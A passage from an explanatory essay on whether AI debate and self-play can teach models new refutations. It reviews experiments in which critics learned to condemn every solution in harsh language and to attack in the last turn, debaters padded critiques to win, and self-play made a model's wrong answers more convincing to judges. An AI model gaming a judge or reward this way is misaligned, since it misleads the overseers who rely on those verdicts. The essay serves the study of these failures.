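0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6,

exactly what it was before. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale. Choi and colleagues prove that a model's belief in the correct answer is a martingale whenever it equals the average belief of the models it listens to. Individual discussions may go well or badly, but on average they don't bring the models closer to the truth.

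Their experiments roughly agree. On seven sets of questions, five copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 76.9% accuracy when they voted without discussion. The best of nine discussion formats averaged 73.8%, and a single copy averaged 72.1%. Preventing models from abandoning correct answers raised one format's average from 70.8% to 82.9%, but this required knowing the correct answers. Nudging models toward the majority answer raised the same format's average to about 76%, but it would be a poor way to find missing refutations, which usually have to defeat the majority view.

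The theorem applies only loosely to debate before a judge, because its models exchange answers without reasons, whereas a good refutation should be more persuasive than a bad one. But it shows that something correlated with the truth has to enter the exchange. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that confidence can serve this purpose if models tend to be more confident when they are right. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a theorem by Hu and colleagues, in which discussion can beat a majority vote if there is a seed of correctness to amplify. An unwritten refutation may have no such seed. Under the martingale result, if models start with a one-in-a-million chance of giving that refutation, the expected chance stays at one in a million however many rounds they debate.

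Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add a term for each model's own critique of what it has read. The expected belief in the correct answer then changes by

δ ÷ (total weight after the update),

where δ is the extra weight that the critique gives to the correct answer, beyond the share that answer already had. Suppose a model has 10 units of weight, six of them on the correct answer. Its critique adds two units, of which 1.5 on average go to the correct answer, and the other models add three. A neutral critique would have given the correct answer 1.2 units, so δ is 0.3. The total is now 15, and the expected belief rises by 0.3/15, from 60% to 62%. If spurious critiques make δ negative, discussion moves the model away from the truth.

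Liu and colleagues trained models to critique better, and discussion then improved the models' accuracy on mathematics problems. These results show that good critique helps discussion, but the models learned to critique from a grounded reward, which depended on whether each model's final answer was known to be correct.

### When self-play runs out of things to learn

Even with a grounded reward, self-play can stop making progress. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines systems in which one model sets problems, solves them and checks the solutions. It uses epiplexity to estimate how much a model can learn from the problems it sets itself. Problems that are too easy leave the model little to learn, and problems that are too hard look like noise to it.

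They ran self-play on small programming tasks, such as predicting a program's output or writing a program to match given examples. In the setup they followed, running the code determines whether a solution is correct. The amount of learnable information nevertheless fluctuated sharply from round to round instead of rising. The model got worse at solving problems, and the problems it wrote narrowed to a few patterns. In earlier work by others, models had drifted toward trivial tasks such as writing a function that returns its input. The experiments were small, and the researchers acknowledge that their measure is new and not yet widely validated.

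One proposal gives three conditions for lasting progress in self-play. Setting and checking problems must be easier than solving them, and both must improve as the solver does. The model needs more capacity or more time to think as the material gets richer. It also needs to look for outside information when its own runs low.

In debate, Alice sets the problem by making a claim, Bob tries to solve it by finding a flaw, and the judge checks his objection. If Bob refutes Alice's claims only one time in a million, he learns almost nothing from them. If the judge doesn't improve along with the debaters, they will eventually make arguments that the judge can't assess. Debate is mainly for fields where answers are hard to verify, and the researchers concede that closing the gap between solving problems and setting or checking them is currently possible only where answers are easy to verify.

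### When the judge rewards common bad objections

The following example shows how a fairly good judge can still teach a debater the wrong thing. Alice has made a false claim, and Bob's possible replies are of three kinds. The true refutation has probability one in a million and wins 95% of the time. Spurious critiques, which persuade the judge without identifying a real flaw, have a total probability of 0.2 and win 30% of the time. Everything else wins 10% of the time. Bob's average reward is therefore

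0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.10 ≈ 0.14.

As before, the expected push on a reply is its probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average:

- For the true refutation, 0.000001 × (0.95 − 0.14) = 0.00000081.
- For spurious critiques, 0.2 × (0.30 − 0.14) = 0.032.

Training reinforces spurious critiques about 40,000 times more strongly than the refutation because the model produces them far more often, even though the judge is three times as likely to accept the refutation. A batch of 64 replies contains about 13 spurious critiques, four of which win, while the refutation appears in only about one batch in 16,000.

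If training followed these averages exactly, the refutation would at first become slightly more common as Bob's weakest replies became rarer. Its probability would peak at 1.25 in a million, when half of Bob's replies were spurious critiques, and fall to about 0.25 in a million by the time 99% were. Because the refutation wins most often, it would eventually replace the spurious critiques, but only after billions of training steps of the size used in the earlier example.

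The judge's accuracy would not reveal the problem. Alice's claim is false, so a verdict for Bob is correct, and the share of correct verdicts would rise from 14% to nearly 30% as he learned to make spurious critiques. The same critiques would lead to wrong verdicts when he used them against true claims.

The table shows what happens if one feature of the example changes and the others stay the same:

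| Change | Push on the refutation | Push on spurious critiques |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.00000081 | 0.032 |
| The refutation always wins | 0.00000086 | 0.032 |
| Spurious critiques win 10% of the time | 0.00000085 | just below 0 |
| Spurious critiques win 5% of the time | 0.00000086 | −0.008 |
| The refutation's probability is 1 in 1,000 | 0.00081 | 0.032 |
| The refutation's probability is 5% | 0.038 | 0.024 |

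Making the judge better at recognising the refutation has almost no effect. If the judge instead gets better at rejecting spurious critiques, training stops favouring them once they win no more often than Bob's other replies. Alice can help with this because she gains by showing the judge that an objection is spurious, which is an advantage of debate over having a judge read Bob's critique alone. But when spurious critiques win only 5% of the time, training mostly favours Bob's other replies, and the refutation remains as rare as before.

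With the original judge, training reinforces the refutation more than spurious critiques only if the refutation's probability is above about 3.4%, roughly 34,000 times its starting value. A smaller increase is enough if the judge also improves. For example, if the refutation's probability is 0.1% and spurious critiques win only 10% of the time, training favours only the refutation.

A grounded reward would not solve the whole problem either. Suppose a proof checker replaced the judge and accepted only the true refutation. Bob would no longer learn to make spurious critiques, but in 64,000 tries he would still have only a 6% chance of making the true refutation at least once.

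## What happened when models were trained on a judge's verdict?

In experiments so far, rewarding models based on a judge's verdict has sometimes made their answers more accurate. It has also trained critics to make spurious critiques when nothing discouraged this, as the earlier calculation with Bob's three kinds of reply would suggest. Most of these experiments use questions with known answers, which the researchers hide from the judge and later use to check whether the winning argument was right.

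### A critic that objected to everything

The clearest case of spurious critiques comes from a small 2026 experiment that *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses as concurrent work. The experiment used the harder problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. One copy of the open model Qwen3-30B proposed a solution and another copy criticised it. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, then accepted or rejected the solution. The proposer was rewarded when the judge accepted the solution, and the critic was rewarded when the judge rejected it.

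The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose during training. It ended higher than that of a proposer trained without a critic, but lower than that of one rewarded for correct answers.

Meanwhile, the judge's verdicts got worse. In the longer version of the debate, the critic spoke twice and had the last word. After about 50 training steps, the judge began to reject more and more correct solutions. Transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotional language. It had also learned to agree at first that the solution looked right, then attack it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same pattern appeared more slowly when Qwen3-30B itself was the judge.

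The proposer could still improve because training compares its solutions with one another. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Most correct solutions lose, but their average reward is still four times that of wrong ones. A developer who only wants better answers might accept this. However, the proposer is probably learning from the judge's remaining ability to recognise a good solution, since a critic that condemns everything doesn't help locate the errors.

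The experiment used a single random seed, so the size of these effects is uncertain. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also notes that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the problems. The researchers limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens, and part of the gain may come from the model learning to work within that limit.

### What a word limit changed

Google DeepMind's experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* was larger, and it went better only after the researchers restricted the critic. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdict sets the reward. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both Alice, who solved a competition problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25.

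In early runs, Bob's critiques grew longer and longer until he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers concluded that "hacking the judge is probably the default result from training with debate". They then penalised critiques that ran over a limit, which they set at 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs. With the limits in place, they compared three kinds of reward:

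| What set Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---:|
| The judge's verdict on her solution alone | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdict after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Whether her final answer was correct | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The researchers consider it more important that debate prevented the collapse in accuracy mentioned earlier. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. With Bob, the judge's verdicts continued to track the truth. When the researchers weakened the judge further, Alice learned to exploit it sooner, but an extra round of debate made up for this.

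This is the best evidence so far that debate can make a verdict reward more reliable. Bob's critiques must have helped the judge tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, or at least made Alice's tricks less effective. But the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of training Bob from the benefit of having any critic.

Two other details are less encouraging for unusual refutations. The researchers also used the known answers to train a critic to convince the judge of the truth. It learned slowly, and they suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy and too hard to change. They also acknowledge that the 150-word limit prevents critics from giving longer explanations that might have helped. Cantor's diagonal argument fits within that limit, but many new methods would need more words.

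### Ordinary critics and selected ones

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried in 2026 to measure the two benefits separately without training any models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, acted as the judge and estimated how likely each solution was to be right after reading each critique. To imitate a well-trained critic, the researchers drew ten critiques and kept the one that most lowered the judge's estimate. To imitate a well-trained proposer, they kept the solution the judge rated highest. This method, best-of-N sampling, is a substitute for reinforcement learning that takes less compute.

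The experiments used 28 questions whose answers were computer programs, Lean proofs or solutions to grid puzzles. Without a critic, choosing the programs the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this. Using the selected critic instead made no measurable difference overall. Letting the proposer reply to the critic improved accuracy on programs and puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs.

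A follow-up in the discussion under the post suggests why. Averaging the judge's estimates over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, but picking out the most damaging critique added very little, except on programming problems where the proposer could reply. So most of the benefit came from what critics usually say, whereas a debate that depends on an unwritten refutation needs a single unusual critique to outweigh all the others.

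On five of the ten programming problems, however, selected critiques did improve accuracy. The researchers explain that the stronger critics were better at working out numerical counterexamples. One problem concerned a random walk that starts at the centre of N arms, each M steps long, and continues until it has visited every point. The proposer guessed that the expected number of steps was

N × M × (N × M + N − 1).

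The formula gives the right answer, 20, for the sample case, where N and M are both 2. Two critiques tested it with N = 2 and M = 1, for which it gives 6. The weaker critique calculated that 6 was correct and left the judge 59% confident in the solution. The stronger one calculated that the answer should be 4, and the judge's confidence dropped to zero.

The correct answer is 5. The walk takes one step to reach the end of an arm and one step to return to the centre. From there it has an even chance of choosing the other arm, and each wrong choice adds two steps, so it needs three more steps on average. The stronger critique is therefore right that the formula fails for this input, but its own calculation is also wrong. Arcadia Alignment presents the critique as a successful counterexample. The judge reached the right verdict by accepting a wrong calculation, and it might accept a similar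 one as evidence against a correct formula.

On another problem, even the strongest critics couldn't find an input that made the program fail. They listed vague or mistaken flaws instead, and selecting the most damaging critiques lowered accuracy.

These counterexamples are the closest any of the debate experiments came to new refutations. The model had just made up the formulas, so nobody had written objections to them before. But testing a formula on small numbers is one of the most familiar ways to object to it, and the critic only had to apply that method to a new case.

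The lack of an overall benefit is weak evidence about what longer training could do. Best-of-N sampling can only select critiques that the model already produces. A critique with a one-in-a-million probability would appear among the 2,500 critiques for a question only about 0.25% of the time. The critics also did not reason privately before they wrote, so they often raised several false objections before a true one, which gave the judge reason to doubt them.

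### Quoting instead of refuting

An earlier experiment also found little benefit from refutation. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had two copies of Llama 3 8B argue for different answers to a question about a short story. The debaters could read the story, but the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted. The researchers assigned one debater the wrong answer and trained both sides to win.

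The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points over the course of training. By contrast, training a single model to persuade the judge, with no opponent, brought no improvement. To find out why debate helped, Arnesen and colleagues varied what the judge saw:

| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---:|
| One side's case | 68% |
| Each side's case separately, with the two scores averaged | 72% |
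| Both cases together, each written without seeing the other | 75% |
| A debate in which each side could answer the other | 77% |

Most of the difference appeared before either side could reply. One-turn debates, which left no room for refutation, produced verdicts as accurate as two-turn debates. Either the debaters weren't refuting each other's points or the judge didn't use their refutations.

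Training made the debaters more informative as well as more persuasive. They quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, and the style of argument they learned also worked on a different judge, GPT-4o. But they improved by copying evidence from a text in front of them, which doesn't require a new idea.

### Judges that follow the critic

Whether a critic learns to refute or only to object depends heavily on how the judge treats its claims. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this without training any models. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model gave the verdict. They scored each judge on how well it identified both correct and incorrect solutions.

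In three of five pairs of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge endorsed fewer wrong solutions. The other two pairs showed no benefit. The critic helped when it recognised errors better than the judge did and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the judges checked much less once a critic was present and treated its opinion as evidence in itself.

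In a later post, Elasky and colleagues also report what happened when the critic was wrong. The figures are the judges' recall, which is roughly the share of cases they got right:

| Critic and judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

When the critic was wrong, the judges' accuracy was close to chance. Part of the drop must come from the questions themselves, since critics tend to make mistakes on hard ones. But Elasky and colleagues think the judges were mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's view, despite instructions to check the solution for themselves. The drop is largest for the second pair, one of those that benefited from debate.

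This deference does limited harm when the critic is free to agree and has no reward for objecting. It becomes dangerous when training rewards the critic for every rejection, because objecting to everything then earns more reward. The critic in the Qwen3-30B experiment learned to do this.

A rubric, a written list of what to look for, can make judges harder to mislead. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or a confident tone could make the worse response look better. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the better response 36% of the time without a rubric and 75% of the time with one. All nine models tested improved. A rubric should therefore help a judge dismiss spurious critiques. But it lists qualities that people already know to look for, and an unfamiliar refutation may not have them.

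### A prover that barely changed

Guan and Hou's experiment with prover-estimator debate, where the questions were again about short stories, gave the models more help than a judge's verdict would provide. Two stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, acted as an oracle and decided by majority vote whether a claim was true.

If a claim has the label y (1 for true, 0 for false) and the estimator assigns it probability p, the penalty is (y − p)². An estimator that always assigns 50% gets a penalty of 0.25 per claim, which it can lower by learning which claims are true. Yet its accuracy stayed at around 60% through up to 100 rounds of training. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly differed from the base model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters didn't learn reliably either.

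In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator rated nearly everything at about 50%. The oracle's labels were also noisy. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can learn, and say their results don't refute the protocol. The simplest explanation is that the models were too weak to play the game. If a prover almost never produces a sensible set of subclaims, training has little to reinforce, however good the incentives are. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether competent players would find new refutations.

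### When nobody argues back

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, examined self-play with no critic. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered school mathematics problems and then judged its own answers without an answer key. Training made the answers it accepted more likely and the ones it rejected less likely. After two rounds, the judge accepted 93.8% of answers, up from 71.6%. Only 20.2% were correct, compared with 20.9% before training.

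The share of answers that a judge accepts is

a × t + (1 − a) × f,

where a is the share of answers that are correct, t is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Training can raise the total by improving a, but here it raised f instead. In one run, f went from 65% to 91%. With a at 20% and t at 97%, the formula gives about 92%, close to the measured figure. When Zhou rewarded correct answers and kept everything else the same, the judge's acceptance rate didn't become inflated in this way. So the verdict reward caused the problem.

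Judges from the Llama and Gemma families, which had played no part in training, also accepted more of the wrong answers after self-play than before. Even when Zhou required judges from all three families to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and an average of 65% across three runs. Of 255 answers that persuaded all three judges only after self-play, 117 had previously persuaded none. This shows that a verdict reward can lead a model to answers it didn't give before, in this case errors that the judges couldn't recognise.

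Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by suppressing the model's reasoning. When the model could reason and got about 84% of problems right, the judge overstated its accuracy by only about 9 points. The overstatement cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so it is most dangerous on questions that models usually get wrong, which are also the questions where people would most want to use debate.

Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before making the comparison almost eliminated the problem. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when Zhou told it to recalculate the answer and reject it if uncertain. This works because the judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself. On programming problems, a smaller judge whose own solutions were mostly wrong did worse with the new rule, so the rule is unlikely to help with questions the judge can't solve. Zhou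 notes that debate works differently, because an opponent can expose the error.

### Filtering the tasks

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found in *Survive or Collapse* that self-play needs more than a grounded reward. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write short Python programs and predict their output. A filter ran each program twice and admitted it to the training set only if it worked and printed the same thing both times.

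The solver's reward came either from running the program or from agreement among 16 of the model's own predictions. The task-writer earned more when the solver failed, judged either by the program's real output or by the output that the task-writer itself had claimed. Before training, the model predicted 14% of outputs correctly. Afterwards, its accuracy depended almost entirely on the filter:

| Basis of the task-writer's reward | Basis of the solver's reward | With the filter | Without the filter |
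|---|---|---:|---:|
| Real output | Real output | 71% | 0.2% |
| Real output | Agreement | 67% | 0.2% |
| Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 0.7% |
| Claimed output | Real output | Not tested | 0.6% |

A reward for agreement alone worked almost as well as a grounded one when the filter was used. Without the filter, even the grounded reward failed, because the training set filled up with programs whose output was unpredictable. Even when the filter let through only 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between agreement and correctness on the training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44. When it let through 40%, the model's accuracy on new tasks fell to 0.4%.

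However, the filter is a form of grounding, since it runs every program. The experiment shows that a check on the tasks can matter more than a check on the answers, but it doesn't show that self-play can work without checks. In debate, the equivalent would be to train only on claims the judge can eventually settle. That might make training more stable, but it would exclude many of the claims people need debate for.

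Rewarding agreement is also a poor way to find rare refutations. If ten of the 16 predictions contain the same error and only one is right, each of those ten gets a reward of 10/16 and the right one gets 1/16. The model in this experiment got better at something it could already partly do. It also ran out of new tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the programs it proposed entered the training set, and it stopped improving.

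### Learning from documents

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) grounded training in documents. One copy of a model reads a passage and writes a question whose answer is in it, and another copy answers without seeing the passage. The question-writer gets the highest reward when the other copy is right half the time, which keeps the questions challenging. A model with 4 billion parameters trained with 20,000 documents averaged 43.9% on tests of mathematics and general reasoning, compared with 40.7% when trained without them.

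The documents give one copy knowledge that the other lacks, so the two are less likely to overlook the same things. A debater trained this way might learn refutations that are in print but little known, such as Marshall Hall's forgotten counterexample from 1947. It couldn't learn an unwritten refutation from the documents, because the answers that set its reward come from existing text.

### Nobody measured whether the critiques were new

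None of these studies reports measuring how new its critiques were. The researchers measured the accuracy of answers and verdicts, how often each side won, and in one case how much the debaters quoted. When they read transcripts, they looked at the critics' tone or at whether the critics had found a counterexample. They didn't search the training data for the same objections or ask experts whether anyone had raised them before.

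The tasks would have made a new refutation hard to notice anyway. A wrong solution to a competition problem usually contains a slip in algebra or a missing case, and people have written about many mistakes like these. A critic could become excellent at such problems without needing a new kind of objection. The successful Google DeepMind experiment is good evidence that debate can help with familiar kinds of error, but little evidence about whether it helps with unfamiliar ones.

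The findings on spurious critiques probably carry over better. A critic that can win by sounding severe or writing at length doesn't need to search for an unusual flaw, and this should be at least as true in fields where the judge knows less. Zhou's result also suggests that lack of exploration isn't the only problem, because self-play did change what the model said, but the judge's weaknesses determined the direction of the change.

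Yu and colleagues measured variety in the questions that models write for self-play, not in critiques. They used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a collection contains. When models wrote 1,000 questions without any examples, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0, GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, and two other models scored lower. Each model kept to its own range of topics, which Yu and colleagues attribute to pretraining. When the prompts drew on 175 example tasks, the score rose to 29.1, higher than the 20.0 of the examples themselves. Part of that difference may come only from 1,000 questions having more room for variety than 175. Still, adding examples to the prompts made a model's questions much more varied without further training, and might do the same for its objections.

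## How could a debater learn refutations in a field no human has mastered?

The best-supported way is to let debaters run programs and experiments and to reward them according to the results. This works only where someone can run a decisive test in time. For other questions, researchers have proposed breaking arguments into steps that a layperson can check, training debaters in fields where answers are known, putting a model's unspoken knowledge into words, and letting debaters read each other's internal activity. Nobody has yet shown that any of these can teach a debater an unwritten refutation. Bonuses for unusual arguments and similar search techniques can widen the range of arguments a debater tries, but something still has to identify which ones are right.

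### Steps that a layperson can check

The earlier debate about Lemma 23.8 ended with the judge deciding whether the "free functor" is unique, without knowing what a functor is. The judge can do this because the inference's validity depends only on its form. With invented words in place of the technical terms, the premises are that the blick is the left dax of the wug, that there is only one wug, and that the wug has only one left dax. Anyone who accepts these premises has to accept that there is only one blick.

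A judge can sometimes check a new concept in the same way. Someone who has never heard of Cantor's diagonal argument can still see that the decimal it constructs differs from the 57th decimal in the list at the 57th digit. Or suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, a test for it is right 99% of the time, and Alice says anyone who tests positive almost certainly has the disease. Bob can refute her by asking the judge to count, without mentioning conditional probability. Out of 100,000 people, 100 are ill and 99 of them test positive, but so do 999 of the 99,900 healthy people. Only about 9% of those who test positive are ill.

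A valid step doesn't make its premises true. Mathematicians would say that a left adjoint is unique only up to isomorphism, so there can be several interchangeable versions, and that there are many different forgetful functors. The judge in the example can't know this and relies on one of the debaters to object. If neither thinks of it, checking the last step doesn't help.

Buhl and colleagues also worry that a false argument could look valid because it defines the same term differently in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the final claim would miss this. They say cross-examination, in which one debater questions the other about its earlier statements, avoids the problem, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. Irving and colleagues consider a related case, a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. In theory this is enough, but they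 suspect real people would make more mistakes this way.

Irving and colleagues are more seriously doubtful about concepts that people use but can't reduce to rules. If debaters can handle a concept mechanically, a judge can check that they followed the procedure. But an experienced nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse without being able to say how they can tell, and a debater would struggle to break that impression down into smaller claims. Irving and colleagues also expect that some sophisticated arguments will need forms of reasoning that people haven't developed yet. A debater would first have to convince the judge that the new form of reasoning is sound, "which might prove to be impossible".

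This approach can therefore produce a correct verdict on a new concept when the debater can restate it as counting, arithmetic or logic. It doesn't help the debater think of the concept, and it can't supply a missing measurement.

### Programs and experiments as evidence

A debater can also run a test and show the judge the result. In Arcadia Alignment's random-walk problem, the critic correctly rejected a formula but wrongly calculated that the answer should be 4. A short simulation would have given a value close to the true answer, 5, so the judge wouldn't have had to trust the critic's arithmetic. A debater can also use tools like this to search for counterexamples like Lander and Parkin's, and can run experiments to find facts that no text contains.

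A system outside the debaters' control could run each program and record the code, inputs and output, which would assure the judge that the result is genuine.

Genuine results can still mislead if a debater chooses which ones to show. Suppose that Alice's claim is false and that each experiment has a 5% chance of supporting it by accident. If she runs 20 experiments, the chance that at least one supports her is

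1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Bob can answer by showing the other results, if the record includes them, or by repeating her experiment. Neither requires a new idea, so an ordinary opponent is a good defence against this kind of deception.

Simulations too long to repeat are harder to deal with. Irving and colleagues point out that if a simulation involves chance, Alice could choose the random events so that every step looks plausible but the final result would almost never happen. For example, any single coin flip could plausibly land heads, but 100 heads in a row happens about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Bob could present another plausible run that ends differently, but a dishonest debater could do the same to cast doubt on a typical run. Irving and colleagues leave this problem open.

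Buhl and colleagues' safety case includes larger-scale experiments. One copy of the AI system would work in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, running any experiments it chose, and send back something like a research paper. Another version of the system would debate whether the paper contained untrue claims, and the developers would use the paper only if it passed every one of several debates. Repeating the debate protects strongly against chance mistakes. If a false paper has a 20% chance of passing one debate, it has only a 0.03% chance of passing five independent ones. But repetition doesn't help if the debaters can't think of the flaw, because the paper will then pass every debate.

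There is good evidence that models can improve on expert work when they can measure the results of their ideas. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) introduced eight new AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate, fixed model wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each task served as the comparison.

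The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which roughly means it needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert to reach the same score. Since the tasks were new, the model couldn't have looked up the solutions, although it may have solved them by combining well-known methods. It saw the result of each experiment before choosing the next, so it didn't have to be right the first time. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately picked tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to check.

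Chen, Wen and Kirchner report a similar result in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, such as deception and flattery, and used public tests to measure whether each method worked. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 human researchers and also worked on larger models and on tests the agents hadn't used. Nobody in either study had to convince a judge, so the results show the value of measurement rather than debate.

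Measured rewards also need protection against cheating. Jaffe and Sherburn had an automated auditor look for forbidden shortcuts. The most common was training on the validation data, the examples set aside for measuring progress. The auditor found no violations in the final submissions of the best current models.

Tools stop helping when a decisive test is impossible, too expensive or too slow. Finding out whether a treatment taken at 30 prevents dementia at 80 takes 50 years. A debater must also think of the right experiment, although broad automated searches partly remove that need. Fuzzing, for example, runs a program on many automatically generated inputs and can crash it with one that nobody had a reason to try.

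### Practising where answers can be checked

Developers could instead train debaters on mathematics, programming and quick experiments, where answers can be checked, then use them in fields where they can't. This relies on transfer, in which learning one kind of task improves a model's work on another. A debater might learn general habits, such as testing extreme cases or looking for unstated assumptions. Transfer should help most with applying familiar objections to new claims, and it might help a debater combine facts from different fields. It can't supply a missing measurement, and it's unclear whether practice at inventing mathematical concepts would help a debater invent the different concepts another field needs.

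If such skills transferred easily, models that excel at mathematics and programming should also be good at judging research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test contains only pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five, 92 pairs in total. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time.

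The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time. Alpöge used the same model to find the Jacobian counterexample. On 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the best result is only weak evidence of skill. When Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

Fable 5 did a little better on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions, reaching 69%. When both proposals answer the same question, models seem to focus too much on how directly each one answers it. Readers discussing *TASTE* on LessWrong also objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models could write little and couldn't search the web.

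*TASTE* also treats the researchers' preferences as the correct answers. This is a particular problem for unwritten refutations, because a model would lose marks for noticing a flaw the researchers had all missed. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks unusual insights. But when nearly every model scores close to chance, poor judgement is a much simpler explanation than superior judgement.

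The human researchers' agreement with colleagues who hadn't taken part in the same discussion rose from 53% beforehand to 68% afterwards, which is mildly encouraging for debate. Some of the original disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, and discussion can correct mistakes like that. But the second figure counts only confident judgements, so part of the increase may come from dropping the less confident ones.

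Other tests suggest that some parts of research judgement are harder for models than others. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models, based on research literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched people on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This test also scores proposals by their resemblance to human work, so a good idea that no researcher pursued would get no credit.

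Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports a similar gap in everyday use. He writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its users want, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will like. This is one commentator's impression, not a controlled test. A debater with the same tendency would probably learn what pleases its judge.

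These findings are consistent with Opus 5.5's success with experiments. In *TasteVal*, a model can try a mediocre idea, see it fail and try another, whereas in *TASTE* it has to predict which idea is better without seeing any results. Much of what looks like good research judgement in *TasteVal* may be skill at learning from feedback, and a debater without a grounded reward wouldn't get that feedback.

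Chen, Wen and Kirchner's methods are the clearest example of successful transfer, since they carried over to new tests and larger models. But these were methods for training models, and performance on every task could still be measured. Buhl and colleagues raise a similar concern about human judges. Developers can check judges' verdicts against known answers in mathematics, but good judgement there may not carry over to fields where the answers are unknown. On present evidence, it is reasonable to hope that familiar kinds of objection will transfer, but there is little basis for expecting transfer to produce new kinds.

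### Knowledge held only as learned patterns

A model can predict something well without being able to explain its predictions. Suppose a model has learned from thousands of measurements to predict which alloys will crack. It may have found a pattern that no metallurgist has noticed and that could refute a claim that a new alloy is safe. To win the debate, though, the model has to turn the pattern into something the judge can check.

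This is easy if the pattern is a simple average. The debaters can halve the data repeatedly, as in the debate about counting primes. Starting from a million measurements, they reach a single one after about 20 halvings. Irving and colleagues note that even simple statistical arguments need this repeated division, and that the debaters must be able to describe each subset in terms people understand.

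But a neural network's judgement may combine a huge number of weak clues in a way the network can't report. Buhl and colleagues warn that turning such knowledge into deductive arguments might require very large argument trees. The debaters have to predict how the paths they don't take would end, so a larger tree could make the game much slower to learn. Buhl and colleagues also suspect that research taste and research plans may be hard to defend with deductive arguments, which would be a problem for a safety case about an AI that does research.

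Paul Christiano proposed a different approach, called learning the prior or imitative generalisation. As motivation, *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains that a model can easily deceive people who lack its knowledge, and that developers can't simply train it to share that knowledge because they can only train it on questions that people can answer.

Christiano's idea is to search for a set of notes, z, that would let people make good predictions by themselves. The best notes are those with the highest value of

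log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z).

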